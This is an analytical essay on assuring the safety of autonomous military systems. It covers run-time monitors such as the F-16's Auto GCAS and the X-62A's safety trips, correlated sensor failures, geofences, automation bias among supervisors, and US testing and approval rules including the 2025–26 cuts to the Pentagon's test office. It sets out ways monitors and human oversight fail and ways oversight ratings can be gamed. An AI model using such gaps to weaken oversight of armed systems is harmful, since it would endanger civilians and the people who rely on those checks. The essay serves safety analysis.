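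A robot can check its backup controller's plans as it runs, so the controller does not always need checking in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that does this. If a new plan is unsafe, the robot can follow the last one that passed. In the paper's simulations of groups of F-16 fighters, the neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft did not collide.

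Run-time assurance is especially useful for software that changes often. Retraining a neural network weakens the evidence from its earlier trials, but evidence about the monitor and the brakes stays valid as long as nobody changes them. The monitor is also small enough for engineers to prove some of its properties. Still, Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding a monitor where a simple controller would do the whole job, because the extra parts can fail and give attackers more targets. They also warn that a monitor is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

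### The F-16's collision-avoidance system

The main example in military service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which uses software to override a human pilot. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

The pilot is the main controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre that rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. While the pilot flies, a computer continuously calculates the path the aircraft would take if the manoeuvre began immediately. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin, which is the patrol robot's stopping-distance test in three dimensions. If the path would touch the margin, the computer starts the manoeuvre, which ends once the aircraft is on course to clear the ground.

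In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Popular Science describes two similar cases in Nevada, in which the system took over at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet. Both pilots regained consciousness during the pull-up and helped recover their aircraft.

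Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same totals in December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The US Navy is also about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

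A list of saves leaves out any crashes that the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a success rate. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 deaths to controlled flight into the ground and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes. Air Combat Command reports that the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 test flights without a failure. If those were independent trials, they would support a claim that the failure rate is below about one in 560. But each flight included an average of about 16 pull-ups, which may not be independent, so the evidence is probably somewhat weaker.

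#### Avoiding nuisance activations

The designers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a part the system depends on has failed. The pilot can override a manoeuvre or switch the system off.

This order makes sense because a pilot who distrusts the system will switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots do so. The designers therefore needed to know how long the system could wait and still act in time.

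In a 1995 experiment, pilots dived towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The researchers measured how much time was left at that point before even an immediate recovery would have scraped the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. An alert pilot would have pulled up before less than that was left, so a system that waited until then would not get in the way. For low flying, pilots can choose a setting with smaller margins, which gives less protection.

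Soldiers would face the same pressure to switch off an armed robot's monitor if it kept stopping the robot for no reason. Suppose the robot's main controller makes a dangerous error on one mission in 100, and the monitor misses one such error in 100. Unchecked errors would then occur on 1 in 10,000 missions. If soldiers switched the monitor off on 5 per cent of missions, the rate would rise to about 6 in 10,000.

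### Machine-learned pilots on the X-62A

The US Air Force has also used run-time limits to fly experimental software it could not fully verify. The X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. DARPA (2023) announced that AI agents from four organisations had flown it with a safety pilot aboard. Later that year, one of the programme's agents flew mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot.

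According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits to keep the X-62A within a safe range. Engineers had proved this system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they added the computers for machine learning. The safety pilots could also disengage the AI independently. Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies, says the Air Force historically prohibited machine learning because of the high risk and the lack of such independent control.

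With these protections, the team could change the AI quickly. The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024) reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, an average of nearly 5,000 per flight. Proving each version correct before take-off would have been very slow at the time.

The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, and Breaking Defense (2024) reported that, according to DARPA, the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. That is encouraging, but there were few flights. Even 21 flights without an intervention would show, at 95 per cent confidence, only that fewer than about 13 per cent of such flights need one.

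The flights have since moved closer to real missions. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used an infrared sensor to intercept other aircraft 27 times over eight flights (D'Urso, 2026, *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*). In July, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising.

The safety trips could stop an agent from overstressing the aircraft during an intercept, but they would not show whether the agent was intercepting the right target.

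### When the controller and the monitor fail together

The 1-in-10,000 figure for the patrol robot came from multiplying 1/100 by 1/100. That is valid only if the monitor is no more likely to fail on missions where the main controller errs than on other missions. Even completely different programs may break this assumption if they use the same sensor.

Suppose a failure of the satellite positioning receiver makes the main controller drive over the boundary and also makes the monitor calculate that the robot is well inside it. If this happens on one mission in 1,000, the rate of unchecked errors becomes

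0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011,

or about 11 in 10,000. Making the monitor's software ten times better would reduce this only to about 10 in 10,000, because nearly all the remaining errors come from the receiver.

A separate sensor for the monitor would help much more. If each sensor fails on one mission in 1,000, and all the failures are independent, the rate falls to about 1.2 in 10,000. But two satellite receivers would not fail independently if an enemy jammed both. The second sensor should work differently, for instance by counting wheel turns.

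Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's navigation system. If that system misread which way was up, the computer could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Other monitors therefore check the incoming data and block the manoeuvre if a supporting part has failed. This prevents Auto GCAS from causing a crash but leaves the pilot without its protection while the fault lasts.

### Why weapon release is harder to guard

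Most flight limits concern quantities that an aircraft can measure, such as its speed and height. A monitor on a weapon can make some similar checks, blocking a shot if the robot is outside its permitted area, its permitted time has run out, it has fired its allowance of ammunition, or its gun points at a position marked as friendly. A shot could pass all these checks even if the robot had mistaken a man's drill for a weapon.

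To protect a person wrongly chosen as a target, the monitor would have to judge the target itself. But there is no simple, trusted program for recognising combatants, and if there were, engineers would put it in the main controller. The monitor would need a second neural network, probably trained on similar images. If the first network chose a wrong target in one encounter in 100, and the second made the same mistake in half of those cases, wrongful attacks would fall only to one in 200 encounters.

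A second network with a different kind of sensor might do better. For example, a thermal camera could reveal that a tank is an inflatable decoy because it has no warm engine. It would be less useful for telling a fighter from a farmer, since both are warm.

The backup action is also less safe for a weapon than for an aircraft. An unnecessary pull-up interrupts a pilot's mission but rarely does other harm, whereas holding fire can get people killed. Suppose a ship's gun would destroy 90 of every 100 incoming missiles without a monitor, and the monitor wrongly blocks 5 per cent of the gun's attempts. The gun would then destroy 85 or 86, and the number getting through would rise by almost half, from 10 to 14 or 15.

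There may also be no later chance to correct a mistake. Auto GCAS can wait while a dive develops because it calculates how long a recovery will take. A machine gun's monitor has to intervene before the gun fires. Operators can call off some missile and drone attacks in flight, but only while the radio link works.

### Limits on place, time and ammunition

Limits that do not depend on what the target is still apply when a robot's perception is completely wrong. If a faulty update made 100 drones, each carrying eight missiles, mistake buses for tanks, they could fire 800 missiles. If each drone needed an operator's permission after its second shot, they could fire at most 200 before anyone had a chance to stop them.

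The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires a weapon to complete its attacks within the period and area that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or request further instructions.

Geographic limits, often called geofences, work best in places where few civilians are likely to be. They depend on knowing where the robot is. If jamming can shift the robot's measured position by 50 metres, the software boundary has to be at least 50 metres inside the real one. If the robot can't measure its position at all, the uncertainty grows over time. A drone flying at 20 metres per second could be 12 kilometres from its last known position after ten minutes.

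A geofence may also conflict with another limit. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence at the same time. One design deals with the more urgent danger first, so the aircraft may cross the boundary while avoiding the ground. That is probably right for a test range, but on a national border the designers would have to decide beforehand whether to let an armed drone cross or let it crash.

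Time limits matter because a commander's information goes out of date. Suppose soldiers have checked that an area is empty, and a civilian vehicle enters it on average once every ten hours. The chance that one enters within half an hour is about 5 per cent, but within six hours it is about 45 per cent. A short limit therefore reduces the danger to civilians even if the robot is no better at recognising them. However, somebody has to check the area again and restart the robot, perhaps under fire.

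Deactivation can fail too. A 1996 protocol on mines, part of the United Nations convention under which countries discuss autonomous weapons, sets limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 per cent may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup can fail in up to one case in 100 and still meet this limit. A battery is a good backup because the mine cannot work without it, and it runs down whether or not the other mechanism has failed.

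A robot is harder to deactivate safely than a mine. A drone that lands when its time runs out may let the enemy capture its weapon and neural network, while one that destroys itself may injure someone nearby. Jamming can block an operator's stop command. Designers can instead make the robot stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue, but then an enemy can disarm it with a jammer. Which failure is worse depends on the weapon. The case for stopping when the signal is lost is much stronger for a long-range drone over a city than for a gun defending a ship.

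### The human supervisor

Many plans for armed robots rely on a person to intervene in situations that software cannot judge. This person is another monitor in the terms of the Simplex architecture and has to meet the same conditions. The person needs information that is free of the robot's mistakes, enough time to act on it, and a way to stop the robot.

The 2016 Arizona flight shows how a human monitor can fail without making a mistake. The student's instructor was watching from another aircraft and called "two recover" over the radio at 12,500 feet, then twice more as the jet fell. He noticed the danger in time, but he could not control the student's jet, and the student could not hear him.

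#### Automation bias

A supervisor may also miss a problem that the computer does not report, or accept a wrong answer because the computer gave it. This tendency is called automation bias. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which students carried out a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. They noticed only 59 per cent of the events it failed to report, while students without the aid noticed 97 per cent. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, its users followed it about 65 per cent of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

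Students in a laboratory have less training and less at stake than soldiers, but in *Automation bias: Decision making and performance in high-tech cockpits* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found similar errors among airline pilots. Some pilots later remembered seeing evidence for the computer's false warning, though there had been none. Pilots who felt personally accountable for their performance checked more often and made fewer errors, but telling pilots they would be held accountable made no significant difference. The Patriot crews of 2003 had been trained to trust their system, which probably made the problem worse.

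A supervisor who missed 41 per cent of the patrol robot's dangerous errors, as the students did, would let through 41 of them in 10,000 missions. The designer who expected her to miss 1 per cent would have predicted only one. The figure for soldiers could be higher or lower, so a designer should measure it instead of assuming that a person will catch nearly everything.

Supervisors also need practice at stopping a robot, but they get little when it is nearly always right. Walsh (2026) reports in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* that an American aviation safety group warned in November 2026 that overreliance on autopilot and declining flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes. Airports address a similar lack of practice by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-ray images that screeners examine. An army could do the same with false targets, provided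 that the robot could never fire at them.

#### Reaction time

Even an alert supervisor needs time to understand what is happening. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when it prompted them. They typically took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. The drivers had no emergency to make them hurry, but taking the wheel is also a simpler task than deciding whether a person is a legitimate target, as a weapon's supervisor must.

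The effect of a supervisor's slow response depends on what the robot does in the meantime. If the robot needs approval before each attack, a distracted supervisor causes a delay, but if it attacks unless she objects within ten seconds, her distraction lets the attack go ahead. The second arrangement is faster and may be necessary against missiles, but it gives much less protection against attacking the wrong target.

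#### How many robots one person can supervise

Armies want one person to supervise many robots, because robots lose much of their advantage if each needs its own operator. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain had 42 US Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles and redirect them in flight. Those supervising 16 performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation. The results suggested that people start to perform badly when they are busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

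One person can supervise more robots when each robot needs less attention. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied military field exercises and found that one commander could manage a swarm of that size. The commander's estimated workload was above the overload threshold only about 3 per cent of the time. But the commander gave orders to groups of unarmed robots and did not have to approve individual attacks.

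The 70 per cent figure gives a rough limit on how many armed robots one person can supervise. If each robot requests approval once every ten minutes, and the supervisor needs 30 seconds to examine each request, she can supervise 14. This assumes the requests are spread out. In an ambush, all 14 robots might request approval at once, and she would not start on the last request for six and a half minutes. While it waited, that robot would have to hold its fire or attack without her approval.

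## How armed forces decide that software is fit to field

Someone has to decide whether the evidence for a robot is good enough to field it, whatever limits engineers have built into it. In the United States, the rules for this decision come from a policy directive, a safety standard and several laws, and the Trump administration has been changing how they work since 2025. One example is the tracked robot with a machine gun that watches a house. Suppose a US Army team wants it to choose and shoot armed fighters by itself, while an operator watches and can stop it.

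### Which weapons need senior approval

The team first has to find out whether the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve the robot. The 2023 version includes a flow chart to help determine this. Breaking Defense reported that experts thought the new version clarified the rules without adding major new limits, but that its length, 24 pages instead of 15, might look intimidating to officials working on robotic weapons.

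Semi-autonomous weapons don't need the extra approval. Supervised autonomous weapons don't need it either if they select only objects as targets and are used to defend other robots, or to defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. Phalanx on a crewed ship seems to fit this exemption because it shoots at missiles. The patrol robot does not fit it, even with an operator who can stop it, because it shoots at people.

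The team could avoid the senior review by having the operator select every target, which would make the robot semi-autonomous. But the same neural network would label people on the operator's screen, and it would be just as likely to mistake a drill for a rifle. *Defining Autonomy*, from the research institute CSIS, argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should also cover the software that combines sensor data and selects targets. Otherwise, a program at headquarters that proposed targets to the robot's operator might not need the review, even if the operator nearly always accepted its proposals.

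### What the officials check

The robot as the team planned it needs approval twice. Before formal development, it goes to the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and to the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior officer. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the one for research. The Department of Defense directive lists what they must verify each time, including:

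| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that they can |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, and somebody monitors changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed reliability in those conditions and shown that engineers can correct unintended behaviour quickly |
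| Law | Lawyers have done a preliminary review | Lawyers have done a full review |

The directive does not specify an acceptable failure rate. It requires testing to "a sufficient standard" for the possible consequences of an unintended attack, and it has the under secretary for research oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Officials could accept one wrongful attack in 1,000 encounters, or no more than one in 100,000, and say they had followed the directive in either case, although demonstrating the lower rate takes about 100 times as many failure-free trials. There is a reasonable case for leaving the number out, since no single figure would suit both a gun that fires at missiles over the sea and one that fires at people in a street. But somebody still has to choose a figure for each weapon, and the directive does not require anyone to publish it.

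The team must also analyse "unanticipated emergent behavior". Testers can't list such behaviour in advance, but they can look for it, for instance by simulating many robots together and examining the runs that go wrong.

### Rating the firing software

For safety engineering, the directive refers the team to MIL-STD-882E, a 2012 US military standard. Safety engineers usually rate a hazard by how severe the accident would be and how probable it is. According to the standard, the probability of a software failure is difficult to determine and cannot come from historical data, so for software it replaces probability with how much control the software has over the hazard.

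Engineers rate severity from catastrophic, which includes any death, down to negligible. They rate control from 1 to 5. The two ratings together give a criticality index, in which 1 calls for the most checking. For a function that could kill someone, the ratings work out like this:

| Control category | What the software does | Criticality index |
|---|---|---|
| 1, autonomous | Acts, with no dependable way to stop an accident in time | 1 |
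| 2, semi-autonomous | Acts, but leaves time for an independent safeguard to step in | 1 |
| 3, redundant fault tolerant | Issues a command that a person or another system must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 |
| 4, influential | Gives an operator safety-related information, but no accident follows if she does nothing | 3 |
| 5, no safety impact | Has no control over the hazard | 5 |

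The hazard is that the robot shoots someone its commanders did not intend it to attack. This could kill the person, so the severity is catastrophic. A bullet crosses a street in a fraction of a second, and an operator who sees the gun turn may have no time to react, so the cautious rating for control is category 1. Together, these ratings give the firing function an index of 1. Adding a ten-second delay in which the operator can object may move the function to category 2, but the index remains 1.

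At index 1, the team has to analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 also drops the analysis of the design. Index 4 requires only the safety tests. A team that skips some of the work at index 1 has to record the software's contribution to risk as high. The programme manager must then either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for someone to accept the high risk. The standard therefore allows a badly checked robot to go ahead if that person accepts the risk.

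The team has an incentive to add an approval button, since that could move the firing function to category 3 and its index to 2. This lower rating is justified only if the safeguards are independent. An operator who sees only the robot's camera picture, with the word "rifle" beside the man, depends on the software she is supposed to check. Students in the automation-bias experiment usually followed the computer's wrong instructions, even though they had independent gauges to check.

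Engineers also learn less from analyzing a neural network's code than from analyzing the Patriot's clock routine. The code that multiplies pixels by weights may be short and free of faults even though the weights contain the mistaken rule about trees. To get the benefit the standard is meant to provide, the team would have to examine the training images and the weights as closely as the code.

### Testing again after a change

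The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* states that any change to the system's operating state, for example through machine learning, would require new testing. A robot that had passed its tests would therefore need new ones if the team later retrained its network to recognise a new type of rifle.

Testers have more discretion under the directive's wording. Later changes must go through "appropriate" testing, using automated tools and simulation where feasible, to confirm that critical safety features have not degraded. A new operating state, such as a mode for working beside a second robot, gets "tailored" extra tests. Changes to how the robot moves from one state to another "may" require operational testing of the whole system. One tester could interpret these terms as requiring thousands of new encounters on a range, while another could run a set of simulated scenarios overnight.

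A changed robot needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what officials approved. Moving it from a desert road to a crowded market would probably require new approval. Retraining is harder to classify, because it may change every weight in the network while leaving the network's structure and job the same. The team would naturally prefer to call retraining a minor update that needs no new approval.

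The directive also requires tests to confirm that engineers can reprogram the robot quickly with new data. This is sensible when an enemy is inventing new decoys every week, but each reprogramming weakens the evidence officials used to approve the robot.

### Waivers and an overdue revision

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver covers the two rounds of approval but not the separate rules on testing. The Pentagon must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days, giving its reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration, according to a summary of the law by AGORA, a database of AI legislation. Because these notices go to committees, outsiders can't readily tell whether the Pentagon has waived the review for any weapon in 2026. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons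 policy* (2026) noted that the Pentagon has also said little about which weapons have gone through the review.

The directive is due for replacement. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. Just Security described the update as still pending in July. The deadline was 3 September, and no new version appears to have become public by early December, so the robot's team would presumably still be using the 2023 text.

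The memorandum gives some idea of what may change. It calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it ordered officials to submit standard methods of testing within 120 days. It defines reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. That is close to the engineers' definition but leaves out the probability and the period of time, which a tester needs to know how many trials to run. The memorandum does not define predictability. Its nearest term is controllability, the ability to monitor a system and correct it. This differs from predictability because an operator may be able to stop a robot whose next move she could not predict, or may foresee a shot but not have time to prevent it.

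Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing (Gallego, 2026). DefenseScoop reported that he also argued that if a hastily fielded weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace, which would give an adversary a reason to cause such an accident. The argument is strongest for weapons with learned components, because the right decoy can fool them repeatedly.

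### British rules and the legal review

Britain's main policy, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936) on dependable AI in defence, published in November 2024, covers AI in general rather than weapons specifically. It applies across the Ministry of Defence, requires teams to assess ethical as well as technical risks, and gives senior officers responsibility for AI in their parts of the organisation. A program that proposes targets to an operator might not need the American senior review, but it would fall under the British rules simply because it uses AI.

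Britain and the United States use similar wording on human control. The British standard is "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, and the American directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In both countries, officials decide what is appropriate for a given weapon.

A treaty also requires Britain to check whether new weapons are lawful. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, any member state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews of weapons, and the directive extends them to modifications of autonomous weapons.

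A lawyer reviewing an ordinary rifle can assume that a soldier will decide whom to shoot. For the patrol robot, she needs to know how often it mistakes civilians for fighters, and in what places. The law prohibits weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target, but no treaty sets the error rate at which a robot counts as such a weapon. The same robot might be lawful in an abandoned border strip but unlawful in a market. A careful review would therefore approve it only for places like those in the trials, so the lawyer's conclusion depends on which scenarios the testers chose.

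No international body checks these reviews, and governments seldom publish them. Two countries could buy the same robot and reach opposite conclusions about it without having to explain why.

### Predictability at the United Nations

An international agreement could set a common standard. The International Committee of the Red Cross recommended in 2021 that governments prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Such a rule would have to specify whether people must be able to predict a weapon's failure rate or each of its actions. A thoroughly tested neural network might meet the first requirement, but hardly any weapon with a learned component would meet the second, and some older weapons might fail it too.

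The countries discussing these weapons under the United Nations convention use different standards even for human control. The Cove reports that 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025, and that Australia was not among them. NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a text, and Russia has long opposed a new treaty. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution to hold further consultations on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. Because the resolution was about holding more talks, the vote does not show how many of the 166 would accept a demanding test of predictability for weapons they want to buy.

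### A smaller test office

Without an international standard, approval of the American robot depends heavily on its test results and on who checks them. The Pentagon's independent checker is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation. Under the directive, the office approves operational test plans for weapons on its oversight list, evaluates whether their testing was rigorous enough, and directs much of the retesting after changes.

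In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 posts by September 2025. The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 fiscal year to 173 in 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. The official record is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), and Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* summarises its findings.

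The list shrank less than the staff did, so by these figures the office went from about 2.1 programmes per authorised civilian post before the cuts to 3.8 afterwards. This somewhat overstates the change, because not all the old posts were filled. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* quotes a defence official who counted 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order. But neither count includes the office's contractor support, which Hegseth also ended.

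Hegseth said that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons deliveries, and the Pentagon expected to save over $300 million a year. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as having finished their tests. Still, staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, often outside their fields. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, though it did not report a case of this happening.

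In the cuts, the office closed its directorate for policy and emerging technologies, an area that matters for armed robots, although it set up new units for cyber and space. It also lost nearly all its most senior civilian posts. GAO found that these posts had put testers "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes (cited by Senator Warren's office, 2026). A general may find it easier to disregard a junior tester who reports that a robot fails in markets.

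The office might never oversee a fairly cheap robot. In February 2026 it was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the "middle tier" route, which lets the services field weapons faster by skipping some of the usual steps. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law. The directive requires realistic testing whichever route the Army chooses, but if the office doesn't oversee a robot, the Army would mostly be judging its own work.

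Outsiders will also have less information about weapons testing. The Pentagon ended its public reports on the subject in August 2026, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026).

### The policies of 2026

In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth promised an "AI-first" fighting force and told the Pentagon to adopt the most advanced commercial models within 30 days of their release. The strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements that are not set by law, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026).

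The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major programmes, but the directive on autonomous weapons is department policy, not law. If Kane and Chaudhry describe the board's power correctly, the board might be able to remove the testing rules that a deputy secretary's waiver leaves in place. There is no public record of the board doing so for an autonomous weapon.

The guidance on software that took effect on 8 September is more cautious. Harper reports that it treats AI-generated code as "unverified input" and makes developers fully accountable for it. Teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. A human must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, which clearly includes the code that fires the robot's gun. As written, this is stricter than practice at the customer-support company described earlier,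 where nearly a third of proposed changes received no human review. But reviewers who face twice as much code may still approve it without much thought.

Three weeks later Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not fully exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a one-page official memo of 30 November that sets a target of initial capability by 1 October 2027. A permanent command of this kind needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

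The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers, and its planners want it to have the power to buy equipment as the individual services do. An organisation that both buys and uses robots could learn from mistakes faster than one that waits for a separate agency, but it would also be under pressure to approve the robots it had promised to deliver. Much will depend on who tests them, which the mission statement does not cover.

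It is also uncertain how closely teams follow the existing guidelines. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey, published by GAO in October, of officials from ten military AI projects, some of them weapons. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, although senior officials must verify monitoring for changes that could cause failures before they let an autonomous weapon into service. Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. The Pentagon division that helps teams apply the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

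### Does less testing save time?

Officials who want faster approval argue that delay is dangerous. In November 2025 Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would take more "acquisition risk" to reduce "operational risk", Defense News reported, meaning it would accept more failed or flawed purchases to get useful weapons to troops sooner. In January 2026 he said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment".

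The argument is most convincing for defences against drones, which kill soldiers every day in a war like Ukraine's. When Hegseth issued new counter-drone orders in October 2026, a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said it would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). The Pentagon issued a corrected version of the orders in November.

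A simple calculation shows when the officials would be right. Suppose a new anti-drone gun would save ten lives a month, and six more months of testing have a 20 per cent chance of finding a fault that would otherwise kill 100 people. Waiting would lose 60 lives and save 20 on average, so the army should field the gun now. If the gun would save only two lives a month, waiting would lose 12 lives and still save 20 on average, so the army should test it first. But nobody knows the chance of finding such a fault beforehand, and a team that has done little testing is poorly placed to estimate it.

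It is also unclear how much of the delay comes from testing. Major weapon programmes take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), but that includes design, funding and production. The directive's senior review does not delay many anti-drone weapons, because it exempts supervised weapons that defend bases against sudden attacks by objects. Kane and Chaudhry report that getting permission to connect software to a military network can take 12 to 18 months by itself.

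Schmidt and Guertin, the last two directors of the test office before the cuts, argue that less testing can delay a weapon's use, because commanders hesitate to use a weapon when they don't know its limits. With a clear report of what worked and what failed, commanders know when they can rely on it. As former directors, the two could be expected to defend the office, and they offer reasoning more than data. But the F-16's ground-avoidance system supports their argument, because experiments with pilots helped its designers avoid the unnecessary pull-ups that would have led crews to switch it off.

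The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake by trusting a system whose weaknesses had already shown up in earlier tests and exercises. A commander who gets the patrol robot without a clear account of its failures might leave it unused, which would waste the time the Army saved by testing less. The commander might instead send it straight into a market, which could be much worse.

### Changing how testing works

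Even most critics of the cuts do not want to go back to the old system, which suited weapons that changed rarely. Testers waited for a nearly finished product, ran a large trial and wrote a report. By then, a modern robot's software might be several versions ahead of the one they had tested.

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations for changing the Pentagon's test policies. They include involving testers when a team first plans a purchase, testing in repeated small rounds, getting regular feedback from users, and making more use of digital twins, computer models that engineers keep matched to a real machine. The Pentagon agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Early involvement could be especially valuable for the patrol robot, because a tester who joined at the start could insist that the robot record its estimates as well as its shots, which is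 much easier to design in than to add later.

Schmidt and Guertin want testing to continue throughout a weapon's life. Units would receive small updates, try them against AI-generated scenarios and be able to return to the previous version. AI could also coordinate tests across several laboratories at once. They warn that testers would have to validate these tools too, and that no opaque algorithm should certify a weapon without human judgement. They also criticise the Pentagon for dismissing experienced testers before it had reliable tools to replace them.

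Trying updates in front-line units works better for some functions than others. If the robot keeps getting stuck in ditches after a navigation update, the unit can restore the old version with little harm done, but it can't undo a wrongful shooting caused by a faulty update to target recognition. The Army could update navigation this way while holding back changes to target recognition until they had passed separate tests, provided that the two parts of the software really were separate.

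Kane and Chaudhry propose a similar division for approvals, in which security officials could quickly give software provisional permission to run on a network, but it would still have to be tested independently to see whether it does its job. They want Congress to pay for testing centres at universities and federally funded research institutes, so that the Pentagon depends less on companies' own assessments of their products. Each new version would go through the same comparison with human analysts. In one such comparison in 2024, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that the Maven targeting software identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for people. Maven has changed a great deal since then, and no newer public figure shows whether it now matches people.

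Another proposal is to give military AI a readiness scale. NASA developed technology readiness levels, which the Pentagon also uses. They run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in real missions. These levels suit hardware whose design stays fixed, such as a gearbox, but retraining a neural network changes the system that was rated. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems*, therefore proposed a version for learned software, with a review at every level and set routes back to earlier levels when a problem appears.

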